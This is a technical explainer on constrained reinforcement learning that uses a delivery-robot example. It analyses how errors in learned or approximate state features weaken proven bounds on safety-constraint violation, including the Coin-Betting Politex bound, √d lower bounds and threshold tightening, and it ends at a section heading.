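# Do Safety-Constraint Guarantees Hold When the State Features Are Learned and Wrong?

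## Constrained decision problems and what their guarantees assume

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep a second quantity, such as collisions or energy use, within a limit. Researchers have proved many guarantees about how well an agent can do this, even while it is still learning. Most of those proofs assume that the agent is given an exactly correct description of its situation. Working systems mostly get their description from a neural network trained on images or text, and such a description is at best roughly right. Whether any of the guarantee still holds then depends on which kind of safety it covers and where its proof uses the description.

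### A robot with a collision budget

The usual model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the current state includes all the past information needed to predict what happens next. A policy is a rule for picking actions in each state, possibly at random.

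For example, suppose a delivery robot works in an office building, and each episode is a shift of H = 100 steps. The state describes the robot's position, speed and load, and the people near it. The robot earns a reward of one for each parcel it delivers, so V_r(pi) is the expected number of parcels it delivers in a shift under policy pi. A robot that maximizes only V_r will take corners too tightly and run into chairs.

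A constrained MDP, or CMDP, adds a second signal and a limit on it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, write that signal as a cost. For the robot, let each collision cost one, and let the limit be two expected collisions per shift. Most of the papers on large state spaces turn the same thing upside down and ask for a utility that reaches a threshold b:

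maximize V_r(pi) subject to V_g(pi) ≥ b

If every step without a collision has a utility of one, a limit of two collisions in 100 steps corresponds to b = 98. A policy's constraint violation is the amount by which V_g(pi) falls short of b, which here is the amount by which the expected number of collisions exceeds two.

The limit applies to an expectation, so individual shifts can far exceed it. A robot that hits nothing in nineteen shifts out of twenty and forty things in the twentieth averages exactly two per shift, so it meets the constraint.

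Suppose the robot has two routes. The fast one delivers 40 parcels with 3.5 expected collisions, which is over the limit of two, and the slow one delivers 10 parcels with 0.5. If the robot instead chooses between them by tossing a coin at the start of each shift, it stays within the limit and delivers more than the slow route, averaging 25 parcels and two collisions. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) stresses that a CMDP may have no optimal policy that is deterministic, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one.

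### The price of a collision

The standard way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on the constraint. The Lagrangian combines the two objectives into one number:

L(pi, Y) = V_r(pi) + Y × (V_g(pi) − b)

Y is the dual variable, which for the robot is a weight on collisions, measured in parcels per collision. At a weight of 5, the fast route scores 40 − 7.5 = 32.5 and the slow route scores 10 + 7.5 = 17.5, so the robot takes the fast route. At a weight of 20, the scores are 10 and 40, so it takes the slow route. At a weight of 10, both routes score 25, which is also the number of parcels the best permitted policy delivers.

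That match is an instance of strong duality, which means that with the right Lagrange multiplier, the highest value of the Lagrangian equals the best reward available within the constraint. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) builds on this property. Strong duality holds for CMDPs, even though the Lagrangian is not concave in the policy, because rewards and utilities are both linear in how often a policy visits each state and action. Primal-dual algorithms use duality directly by alternating between updates to the policy and the multiplier. They improve the policy for the current multiplier, then raise the multiplier if the estimated utility is below b and lower it if the estimate is above b.

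How high can the right price go? The answer depends on the slack, written zeta, which is how far the safest available policy beats the threshold. (Several papers write it as gamma, a letter better kept for the discount factor, the weight that makes later rewards count for less.) The slow route has 0.5 expected collisions against a limit of two, so if nothing safer exists, zeta = 1.5. The requirement that zeta be above zero goes by the name of Slater's condition. Call the slow policy pi_safe, the best permitted one pi_best, and the right price Y_opt. No policy can score above the maximum of the Lagrangian, and pi_safe is no exception, so

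V_r(pi_best) ≥ V_r(pi_safe) + Y_opt × zeta

and therefore

Y_opt ≤ (V_r(pi_best) − V_r(pi_safe)) / zeta

For the robot, the bound is (25 − 10) / 1.5 = 10, which happens to be exact. Those two rewards are not known in advance, so an algorithm has to use the full range the reward could span. With at most one unit of reward per step, that range is H, and the bound becomes H / zeta, or about 67 parcels per collision. With a slack of 0.1, it would be 1,000.

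This bound matters because the Lagrange multiplier scales the learner's estimate of utility, including any error in it. If the robot misjudges a route by a tenth of a collision, the Lagrangian shifts by one parcel when the multiplier is 10 and by a hundred parcels when it is 1,000. Small slack allows a larger multiplier, which can magnify every later error, including errors in the features.

### Four meanings of "safe"

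Papers in this field use "safe" for at least four different guarantees, and a single training run can satisfy some of them while failing the others.

The weakest guarantee covers only the final policy. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2022) shows that its algorithm can return a policy whose utility is within a small error of b, using a number of samples that grows as one over that error squared. The returned policy is drawn at random from all the policies the algorithm tried. It nearly meets the constraint on average over the draw, but a particular draw may violate it badly, and the guarantee doesn't cover the robot's collisions during training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which allows a small violation, from strict feasibility, which allows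 none. Its algorithm loosens the limit in the first case and tightens it in the second.

The next two guarantees cover the training period, and they differ only in where the total gets cut off at zero. Let pi_k be the policy in episode k, out of K episodes:

soft violation = max(0, sum over k of (b − V_g(pi_k)))

hard violation = sum over k of max(0, b − V_g(pi_k))

The robot now trains with a primal-dual algorithm whose Lagrange multiplier hovers around 10. The robot takes the fast route when the multiplier is just below 10, which raises the multiplier, and the slow route when it is just above 10, which lowers it. Four shifts might look like this.

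| Shift | Expected collisions | Excess over the limit of 2 | Overruns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The soft violation is zero and the hard violation is three. After a thousand such shifts, the soft violation is still zero, but the hard violation has reached 750. The returned policy chooses between the two routes by coin toss, which is optimal. The robot therefore meets the first two standards perfectly, even though it is well over the limit in half its shifts.

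Efroni and colleagues described this problem as error cancellation. Müller and colleagues saw the pattern in simulation and trace it to the optimization method itself, which circles the solution and converges only on average. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024), in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, use nearly the same alternating example to argue for the hard measure. If the hard violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, then episodes that miss the threshold by any fixed amount become rare. Any bound on hard violation also bounds soft violation, but a bound on soft violation doesn't guarantee that such episodes become rare.

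State-wise safety is stricter still, because it drops the expected total and requires that no visited state be unsafe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) adds up the excess at every step, so a safe step cannot offset an unsafe one within the same episode. By that count, even a robot with exactly two collisions in every shift keeps accumulating violations. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, require the policy to choose from a set of safe actions in each state. State-wise safety is the natural requirement for collisions with people, but it can be a poor fit elsewhere. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a drone, which can tolerate a burst of high energy use but not an empty battery.

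Papers use these terms inconsistently, so the formula is a better guide than the name to which violation is meant. Müller and colleagues write "weak" and "strong" for soft and hard. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025), which studies the one-state problems known as bandits, uses "soft" for the sum of overruns, called the hard violation above, and "hard" for meeting the constraint in every round.

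### Feature maps and the linear MDP

With a few hundred states, an agent can keep a separate estimate for each one. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it has to generalize from the images it has seen. A feature map, phi, turns a state and an action into a vector of d numbers, such as speed and distance to the nearest person, and the agent learns to compute its estimates from those numbers.

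In a linear MDP the feature map captures the problem completely. The reward and the utility are linear functions of phi(s, a), and so is the probability of every possible next state:

P(s' | s, a) = phi(s, a) · mu(s')

Here mu is an unknown function that attaches d numbers to each next state. The long-run utility of taking action a in state s is the utility now plus the expected utility later. Under this assumption, both parts are linear in phi(s, a), so for every policy their sum is phi(s, a) · w for some vector w. The agent can find w by regression without estimating the full transition rule, and the difficulty depends on d instead of on the number of states.

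*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, 2019) gave the first efficient learning algorithm for this setting, though without constraints. At each step the algorithm fits w by least squares and adds a bonus to the estimate. The bonus is large where the data contain few similar feature vectors, which leads the agent to try unfamiliar actions, and it shrinks as data come in. It measures only how much data the agent has, so it shrinks even if phi is wrong, and the algorithm then treats a wrong estimate as reliable.

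The assumption is demanding because, for the robot, a short list of sensible measurements would have to combine linearly into the exact probability of every next situation. Using a separate indicator for each state-action pair as the features always satisfies the assumption, but then d equals the number of pairs and the problem is no easier.

### What exact features have bought

The guarantees are strong when the feature map is exact. In their 2022 paper, Ghosh and colleagues added a penalty for constraint violation to Jin's algorithm. They proved that soft violation and regret (the reward lost against the best permitted policy) both grow no faster than the square root of d³H⁴K after K episodes, up to constants and logarithms.

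The proof requires a softmax policy instead of one that always picks the highest-scoring action. In the robot example, when the penalty per collision is near 10, the two routes score almost the same on the combined objective but differ by three collisions. An agent that always takes the higher score can switch routes after a tiny change in its estimates, so the proof cannot bound its utility. A softmax policy avoids this jump because its action probabilities vary smoothly with the scores.

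Later work strengthened the guarantee or weakened its conditions. All of the results below require the exact feature map.

| Result | What it bounds | Growth with K | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2022 | Soft violation | Square root | Positive slack, with zeta known |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2024 | Hard violation | Square root | No slack, but very heavy computation |
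| Kitamura and colleagues, 2025 | Violation in every episode | Zero | A known strictly safe policy |
| Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* | Violation at every step | Zero | A known safe action |
| Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* | Soft and hard violation | Square root | Rewards and constraints revealed after each episode |

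The 2024 algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues searches for a suitable Lagrange multiplier within every episode, so it cannot offset an unsafe episode with a safe one. According to Kitamura and colleagues, the computation this search requires grows as K to the power H, which rules it out for any real robot. *Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* later gave an efficient algorithm whose rate is nearly optimal when there is slack in the constraints and slower when there is none. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues reached the square-root rate for hard violation with an efficient algorithm that doesn't need slack, even when an adversary picks new rewards and constraints for each episode. In another line of work, *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses a safety margin that decays over training to keep hard violation close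 to a constant.

Liu and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in problems small enough to list every state, an agent that knows one strictly safe policy can avoid violations altogether with high probability. If it knows only that such a policy exists, it can keep the soft violation below a constant. Kitamura and colleagues extended the zero-violation result to linear CMDPs. Their agent computes a pessimistic estimate of each candidate policy's utility, one that is almost certainly below the true value, and runs the candidate only if this estimate is at least b. If no candidate passes, it runs the known safe policy and collects more data. The number of these fallback episodes grows only logarithmically with K.

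The zero-violation guarantee requires that the pessimistic estimate never exceed the true utility, which follows from the exact linear structure. If the feature map does not capture some of the danger, the estimate can exceed the true utility and an unsafe policy can pass the check, so the proof fails at its first step.

Even with perfect features, these bounds become informative only after many episodes. Violation per episode can never exceed H, so a cumulative bound of the square root of d³H⁴K improves on this trivial limit only once K exceeds d³H². For a robot with ten features and 100 steps per shift, that is ten million shifts, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bringing the guaranteed average down to one excess collision per shift takes a hundred billion. Real behaviour is probably much better. Ghosh and colleagues tested their 2022 algorithm on a toy job-scheduling problem with ten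 states, two actions and ten steps, where improving on the trivial limit would take 800,000 episodes by the same calculation. Over 200,000 episodes, the cumulative violation fluctuated and moved towards zero. The theorems are therefore better evidence about how violation scales than about how many collisions to expect.

### When nobody supplies the features

A low-rank MDP has the same linear structure, but the agent does not know phi. It receives a set of candidate feature maps, or candidate transition models, and has to pick one from data. The standard assumption, called realizability, is that the set contains the true one. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a finite set of models that contains the true transition rule, and chooses among them by maximum likelihood. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for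 Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) assumes a finite set of feature maps that contains the true one. These two papers gave the first regret and violation bounds for learned features.

Learning the features changes the problem in at least two ways. An error in phi distorts both the reward estimate and the constraint estimate, and the Lagrange multiplier links the two. The agent also has to try actions it would not otherwise choose, because features fitted only to careful driving may be useless for anything else. Zhou and colleagues point out that these trial actions can cause real collisions even when the trained policy is safe.

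Practical systems depart further from the theory by using an encoder, a neural network that compresses an observation, such as a camera image, into a shorter vector called the latent state. Nothing in the encoder's training forces it to resemble the phi of a linear MDP. A world model combines an encoder with a learned rule that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The agent can then plan, estimate its constraint, or run a step-by-step safety check, such as a barrier function, using only latent states.

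### How a representation can be wrong

The guarantees fail most clearly when the true features are not among the candidates. Liu and colleagues say their 2026 guarantees do not extend to this case. The trained policy may still be safe, but the theorem gives no numerical guarantee, however good or bad the nearest candidate is.

A subtler failure arises because training reduces the average error on the data, while the proofs need the error to be small everywhere, or at least wherever the policy may go. Suppose the robot's collision estimate is perfect in 9,900 of 10,000 logged states and off by one collision in the other 100, all of them in front of glass doors. The average error is only 0.01. Constrained training then searches for policies that deliver many parcels with few predicted collisions, and a shortcut through the glass doors appears to do both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this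 gap in their own work. Their theorem covers a procedure that searches for the worst-case prediction error, but their experiments skip that search and train an encoder to predict the next state, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Sometimes the observations lack the information needed to predict violations. Suppose a robot's camera cannot show how heavy its load is, and a heavy load doubles the stopping distance. Two situations can then produce the same image, one with 0.2 expected collisions ahead and the other with 1.0. Any estimate based on the image alone must be wrong by at least 0.4 in one of them. More data or a bigger network will not help unless the robot also remembers how it braked a minute ago. A latent state computed from the image alone is not Markov, so the problem is partially observable. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*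 (2026) bounds the average violation in that setting, which does not rule out individual violations.

The mildest case is a fixed feature map that almost fits. The misspecification error, eps_b, is the largest gap, over all states and actions, between a true value function and the best linear function of the features. In the glass-door example, eps_b may be close to one even though the average error is only 0.01, and in the heavy-load example it is at least 0.4. When eps_b is small, a proof can account for it by adding a term to the violation bound, but more episodes do not remove that term.

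## Fixed features that almost fit: the Coin-Betting Politex bound

When the feature map is fixed and nearly right, a proof can bound how much its error adds to the constraint violation. Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022) proved such a bound for their algorithm, Coin-Betting Politex, in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*. The agent receives a feature map with d numbers for each state and action, and never changes it. The paper assumes that, for every policy, the misspecification error is at most eps_b for both the long-run reward and the long-run utility. A linear MDP satisfies this with eps_b = 0.

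The paper uses discounted totals, in which a utility received k steps from now counts gamma^k as much as one received now. With gamma = 0.9 and at most one unit of utility per step, a policy's total utility lies between 0 and 10. Suppose the delivery robot earns one unit for each step without a collision, and its safest policy never hits anything, so it earns 10. A threshold of b = 9 then permits a discounted total of one collision and leaves a slack of 1.

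The algorithm works as follows.

1. Choose a coreset, which is a small set of state-action pairs with a weight on each.
2. Ignore the reward and train for utility alone. The amount by which the result beats b is the estimate of the slack, zeta. Cap the price of violation, Y, at U = 2 / (zeta × (1 − gamma)), which is twice the highest value the right price can take.
3. Start m trajectories of the current policy from every pair in the coreset, average the reward and utility they collect, and fit a linear function of the features to each by weighted least squares.
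4. Shift the policy towards actions with a high estimated reward plus Y times estimated utility.
5. Adjust Y by the usual primal-dual rule, and go back to step 3.

Steps 4 and 5 use coin betting. Each update resembles a bet whose size depends on how well earlier bets did, so the learning rate doesn't need to be tuned by hand. Coin betting affects how fast training converges but not how feature errors spread. The main theorem covers any pair of update rules, and ordinary gradient steps would leave the same feature term in the bound.

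Step 3 also requires the agent to be able to start from any coreset pair, which usually means having a simulator. The final guarantee is only a soft one.

### How least squares enlarges the feature error

The agent sees utilities only at the coreset pairs and has to extrapolate to all the others. Let theta be the best linear function, and let miss(z) be the gap between the true value at pair z and the prediction phi(z) · theta. No miss is larger than eps_b. Leaving sampling noise aside, the weighted least-squares fit differs from theta by

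theta_fit − theta = G⁻¹ × (sum over coreset pairs z of w(z) × miss(z) × phi(z))

where w(z) are the weights and G is the weighted sum of the matrices phi(z) phi(z)ᵀ. At a new pair x, the prediction therefore shifts by a weighted sum of the misses at the coreset pairs. In the worst case all of them push the same way, and the shift can reach eps_b times the square root of phi(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ phi(x). That quantity is large when x lies in a direction the coreset hardly covers.

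How large it gets depends on the choice of coreset. A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 guarantees that some coreset of at most d(d + 1)/2 pairs keeps phi(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ phi(x) at or below d for every x. The best linear function can itself miss by eps_b at x, so altogether

value error ≤ eps_b × (1 + √d)

With d = 64 and eps_b = 0.01, the value error is at most 0.09. A small example reaches this limit exactly. Suppose the coreset has 64 pairs, each with a one in a different feature and zeros elsewhere, and the true value at each is 0.01 above the best linear function. The fit then sets every coefficient 0.01 too high. For a new pair whose 64 features all equal 1/8, the prediction is too high by 64 × 1/8 × 0.01 = 0.08. If the true value there is 0.01 below the best linear function, the total error is 0.09. The small coefficient errors add up because all 64 features of the new pair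 are nonzero.

### From a wrong value to a broken constraint

With a slack of 1, the optimal Lagrange multiplier Y_opt is at most 10, and the cap U on the multiplier is 20. The value error, eps_v, appears in three places in the proof of the main theorem.

The policy update uses estimated reward plus Y times estimated utility, and this combined score can be wrong by (1 + U) × eps_v = 1.89. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error accumulates over about ten steps and can reach 18.9. The update to Y compares b with an estimated utility that can be wrong by 0.09. Because Y can be as large as 20, this adds another 1.8. The policies can therefore fall short of the optimum by 20.7 on the combined objective, even after perfect optimization.

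The last step converts this shortfall into a violation. A policy that misses the threshold by x can out-earn the best permitted policy by at most Y_opt × x, because Y_opt is the exchange rate between reward and utility at the optimum. The proof charges U × x for the same miss, so the policy ends up at least (U − Y_opt) × x behind. It cannot be more than 20.7 behind, so x is at most 20.7 / 10, or about 2.1. In general,

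violation ≤ eps_v × [(1 + U) / (1 − gamma) + U] / (U − Y_opt)

This expression does not depend on the number of training iterations, so more training cannot reduce it. The paper's corollary for Coin-Betting Politex rounds the bracket up to get a simpler formula, which gives a bound of about 3.7.

These numbers are large on a scale of 0 to 10. The robot is permitted one discounted collision, but the tighter bound allows about three. Each unit of feature error becomes 207 units of possible violation. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require an eps_b of about 0.0005, or one part in 20,000 of the utility scale.

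The true constant may be even larger, because the printed proof appears to omit a factor of two at the policy update. That step compares two policies, and the errors add if one policy favours an action whose value the fit overstates and the other favours an action whose value it understates. Restoring the factor raises the allowance from 2.1 to about 4.0 but doesn't change how the bound grows with d, eps_b or gamma.

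One might expect a small slack, which permits a higher price, to make the violation much worse. In this bound it hardly matters. Substituting the formulas for U and the highest possible Y_opt gives

violation ≤ eps_v × (zeta + 2 + 2 / (1 − gamma))

so cutting the slack from 1 to 0.1 moves the bound from 2.07 to 1.99. A high price magnifies the error, but it also punishes violation harder, and the two effects nearly cancel. The reward guarantee gets no such relief. It allows a loss of 20.7 when the slack is 1 and of about 199 when the slack is 0.1, and the most any policy could lose is 10. Even in the favourable case, then, a policy that earned nothing would satisfy the theorem. Raising the cap U far above 20 would push the violation bound down towards 1.0, but only by making the reward bound worse.

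Small slack does cause a problem in step 2, because the agent estimates zeta from the same imperfect features. If the true slack is below 0.09, the estimate can be more than twice the true value. The cap may then fall below the optimal Lagrange multiplier, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

All of these figures ignore sampling and optimization error. Under the paper's worst-case formulas, getting the sampling part of the value error down to 0.09 with 95% confidence would take about 4.7 million trajectories from every coreset pair in every iteration. The optimization term in the corollary reaches 0.1 only after about 100 million iterations, even if the initial policy is already optimal. Real training runs need far fewer trajectories and iterations, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

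### Earlier bounds and the distribution-mismatch factor

Two earlier algorithms also have guarantees with approximate features. Ding et al. (2020) proposed a primal-dual method, and Xu et al. (2021) proposed CRPO, which has no dual variable. Jain and colleagues rewrote both guarantees in a common form to compare the feature terms. Both contain a distribution-mismatch factor, M, in place of √d. M is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the best permitted policy visits a state and how likely an episode is to start there.

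M can easily be very large. If the robot is equally likely to start at any of 1,000 positions, and the best policy spends half its time at a single loading bay, then M is at least 500. If every shift starts at the charging dock, M is infinite, because the best policy visits corridors where no shift starts.

The table puts the example's numbers into all three terms. It leaves out constant factors, which differ between the papers, so only the growth of the terms is comparable.

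| Algorithm | Feature term in the violation bound | M = 1 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-Betting Politex | eps_b × √d / (1 − gamma) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Xu et al., 2021 | eps_b × M / (1 − gamma)^2.5 | 3.2 | 316 |
| Ding et al., 2020 | (eps_b × M / (1 − gamma)³)^(1/4) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The term in the last row scales with the fourth root of the feature error, so cutting it by a factor of ten would require features that are 10,000 times more accurate.

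The Coin-Betting Politex bound does not depend on M because its coreset covers the feature space regardless of which states a policy visits. However, the agent must be able to start trajectories anywhere in the coreset, and the bound includes a factor of √d. With 4,096 features, its entry would be 6.4, which is worse than both alternatives at M = 1. The coreset is therefore the better choice when a simulator is available and the feature vector is short. Without a simulator, the agent cannot collect the data that the bound relies on.

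### What the experiments tested

The paper's main test is a five-by-five gridworld with 100 state-action pairs. Leaving one special square earns a reward of 1 and a utility of 0.1, leaving another earns a reward of 0.5 and a utility of 1, and everything else earns nothing. The agent has to divide its time between the two squares. The experimenters made the features imperfect with tile coding, which groups neighbouring situations under a shared feature. They tried 40, 56 and 80 features. At each size, Coin-Betting Politex closed the reward gap faster than the two earlier algorithms and was much less sensitive to its settings.

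The other environment is Cartpole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. The modified version has two constraints. One gives utility while the cart stays out of four narrow bands of track, and the other while the pole leans less than 4 degrees. All three algorithms met both constraints at similar reward, and Coin-Betting Politex's performance again varied least across settings.

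These results are good evidence that the algorithm is easy to tune, but they provide very little evidence about feature error because the experimenters never measured eps_b. They could have measured it in the gridworld, which has only 100 pairs, by computing the true values of any policy and then finding the best linear fit with a small linear program. Without eps_b, nobody can tell whether the observed violation was close to the bound or far below it.

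Other choices also separate the experiments from the theorem:

- In the main gridworld runs, the agent drew 300 samples for every pair, so it never had to extrapolate to an unseen one. A separate run with 56 features did use a coreset, and performed about as well at lower cost.
- The Cartpole runs used 4,096 features and no coreset, because building one is hard in a continuous space. The experimenters encouraged exploration with an entropy bonus instead, and the √d guarantee doesn't cover that.
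- The price update in the theorem performed poorly in practice, so the experiments used a heuristic version with one adjustable constant.
- For Cartpole, the highlighted curves show the settings with the highest return among those that satisfied both constraints. Every highlighted curve was therefore bound to satisfy them.

The paper's tests of "environment misspecification" keep the settings tuned for a discount factor of 0.9 but change the factor to 0.7 or 0.8. In one such test, CRPO missed the constraint at 0.8. Every state-action pair had its own feature in that test, so the features were exact.

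### Is the square root of d real?

For the worst feature maps, neither a better method than least squares nor a tighter proof can remove the factor of √d. The argument goes back to *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang, 2019), which proved that an agent with good but imperfect features may need a number of samples exponential in the planning horizon. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) reduced the idea to a problem with one decision.

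An agent chooses among k actions, each with a feature vector of length one. The vectors are nearly perpendicular, with the inner product of any two at most eps in absolute value. One secret action gives a reward of 1, and all the others give 0. A linear function whose coefficients are the secret action's feature vector predicts exactly 1 for that action and at most eps in absolute value for every other, so it fits all the rewards to within eps.

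But the feature vectors are the same whichever action holds the reward, so they don't help the agent find it. Each wrong guess returns zero and rules out only that action. The agent has to try (k + 1)/2 actions on average, the same as it would with no features. And k can be huge, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d.

Shrinking the hidden reward shows where the difficulty ends. For some feature maps, Lattimore and colleagues proved, finding an action within c × eps of the best takes at least

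½ × exp((d − 1) / (8c²))

trials. With 4,096 features and c = 5, that is about 390 million. When c is near √d the formula demands almost nothing, and the same paper has a matching positive result. By trying about 4d log log d well-chosen actions, an agent can always get within roughly 2.8 × √d × eps of the best. So an agent that accepts an error of order √d × eps can learn quickly, and one that insists on much less may have to try almost everything.

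At d = 64 and c = 2, the general formula requires fewer than four trials, which is too weak to be informative. A stronger example uses the Kerdock codes, which give 2,112 unit vectors in 64 dimensions whose pairwise inner products are all 0 or 1/8 in absolute value. If one secret action among these has value 0.08 and the rest have value zero, a linear function fits to within 0.01. A coreset of 64 mutually perpendicular vectors from the collection is optimal by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz criterion. With this coreset, unless the secret action is one of the 64, the agent observes only zeros, predicts zero everywhere, and is wrong by 0.08 at the secret action. An agent that tried 380 actions of its choice would still miss the secret action about four times in five. This construction therefore achieves the amplification in the worked example to within 0.01.

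*Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) extends the result to sequential problems. It chains bandits together to construct approximately linear MDPs in which every algorithm loses on the order of √d times the feature error at each step.

Ordinary supervised learning has no such penalty because only the average error matters, and one bad prediction among 2,112 barely changes it. But an agent that optimizes over actions may choose an action because of that bad prediction, as with the robot's shortcut through the glass doors.

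Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, replied that the hard instance uses features nobody would want. Someone could generate them without knowing anything about the rewards, so their approximation error is low only because they have many dimensions. For rewards between 0 and 1, the instance requires eps × √d to be at least √(8 ln k). Few features with a small error must contain real information, and Van Roy and Dong showed that an agent can efficiently find an action within 1/4 of the best when eps × √d is at most 1/100.

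The worked example falls just inside the good region described in the reply. An eps_b of 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 10 is 0.001 in the reply's units, and multiplying by √64 gives 0.008. That is reassuring about learning in general, but the tolerance of 1/4 corresponds to 2.5 units of utility, which is more than the whole slack. The reply's formula for the achievable tolerance also contains a factor of about √d. The reply explains why good features usually allow an agent to learn something useful, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy at the level of eps_b.

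### Hiding a cost instead of a reward

None of these bandit papers deals with constraints, so the following example extrapolates from their instance. It keeps the 2,112 actions and the 64 features, but gives the secret action a cost of 0.08 and the others a cost of zero, and sets the cost limit at 0.04. The features still fit the costs to within 0.01.

The agent's task is now easier in one respect, because it only has to stay away from the secret action to avoid a hidden cost, while it would have to find that action to collect a hidden reward. It can safely repeat any action it has tried and found to have no cost. Certifying the actions it hasn't tried is hard, because ruling out a hidden cost among them means trying nearly all of them.

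That matters once the reward favours an untried action. Suppose the reward is exactly linear in the features and highest at the secret action. Coin-Betting Politex predicts zero cost for that action and shifts its policy to it. The policy then stays there, because the algorithm fits costs only to trajectories that start from the coreset and uses the fitted function even to check the constraint. The costs the policy actually incurs never enter the estimate, so further training would never reveal the problem. The penalty for violation gradually falls to zero while the true cost is twice the limit.

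A fairly easy way to check a limit on an expected total is to run the finished policy from its normal starting states and average the results. About 18,000 trajectories are enough to estimate a total utility to within 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10, with 95% confidence, however bad the features are. That is far tighter than a bound of 2.1. But the test covers only that policy, comes after training, and can itself cause collisions if it is run outside a simulator.

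### What newer results change

The worst case requires unhelpful features, so recent research has mostly focused on which features avoid it. *Beyond Least Squares* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2025) shows that the Lebesgue constant controls the amplification when an agent fits by least squares to randomly drawn data. This constant, from approximation theory, measures how much a fitting procedure can enlarge an error. It depends on the features and on where the data lie, so √d is only an upper bound for a well-chosen coreset.

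The ceiling can be far too pessimistic. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) studies kernel methods, which in effect use infinitely many weighted features. If the features are waves of increasing frequency and the weights fall steadily as the frequency rises, the amplification grows only logarithmically instead of as a square root. When the agent chooses its own data, the paper removes the extra factor by splitting the space into regions and fitting each one separately, so a misfit in one region cannot disturb predictions in another. For the robot, an error about glass doors would affect predictions only near those doors.

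The same paper also constructs a kernel for which the square-root growth occurs, so the smoothness condition cannot be dropped. A hand-built map of positions and speeds might satisfy it, but the last layer of a neural network is not guaranteed to.

Sparsity also helps, at least in bandits, though Lattimore and colleagues were "only modestly optimistic" in 2019 that it would. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) shows that if only a few of the d features matter, an agent can get within a constant multiple of eps of optimal using a manageable number of samples. Extending this result to sequential problems is harder. According to *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024), the standard approach of passing value estimates backwards from step to step gives a worse guarantee there.

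Two papers question whether approximation error is the right thing to measure. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) proves that policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to increase reward, can reach the best policy even when the features fit the rewards badly. In a bandit example from *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), no policy is more than 3 below the best and the approximation error is 14.2, yet the method succeeds. In another example, the error is zero and the method fails.

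This helps with reward but not with constraints. To maximize reward, an agent mainly needs to rank its actions correctly, and badly scaled predictions can still produce the right ranking. A constraint sets a threshold, so the size of the predictions matters too. If the robot predicts 1.0 and 1.5 collisions for two routes that really cause 2.5 and 3.5, it has ranked them correctly, but either route will break a limit of two.

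The guarantees that depend on eps_b also require someone to know it, or at least an upper bound on it. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) shows how much this matters. Given a known bound on the misspecification, its algorithm widens every confidence interval by that bound times √d. Without a known bound, features that are somewhat wrong are in effect no more useful than no features. Jain and colleagues' algorithm can run without this information, but then nobody can say whether the violation it may cause is 2.1 or 0.02.

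## Tightening the threshold to absorb feature error

If feature error can make a policy exceed its threshold by some known amount, the obvious fix is to train against a stricter threshold. A robot that may average two collisions per shift trains with a limit of 1.5, so it can exceed that limit by up to half a collision and still average no more than two. In the office example, the stricter limit lets the robot take the fast route in only a third of its shifts instead of half, so it delivers 20 parcels on average instead of 25. The loss of 5 parcels is the margin of 0.5 collisions times the 10 parcels gained per additional collision allowed.

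The margin must be at least as large as the violation it is meant to absorb. But a larger margin leaves less slack, which is the amount by which the safest policy satisfies the threshold. Tightening the threshold therefore works only up to a limited amount of feature error.

### How Confident-NPG-CMDP works

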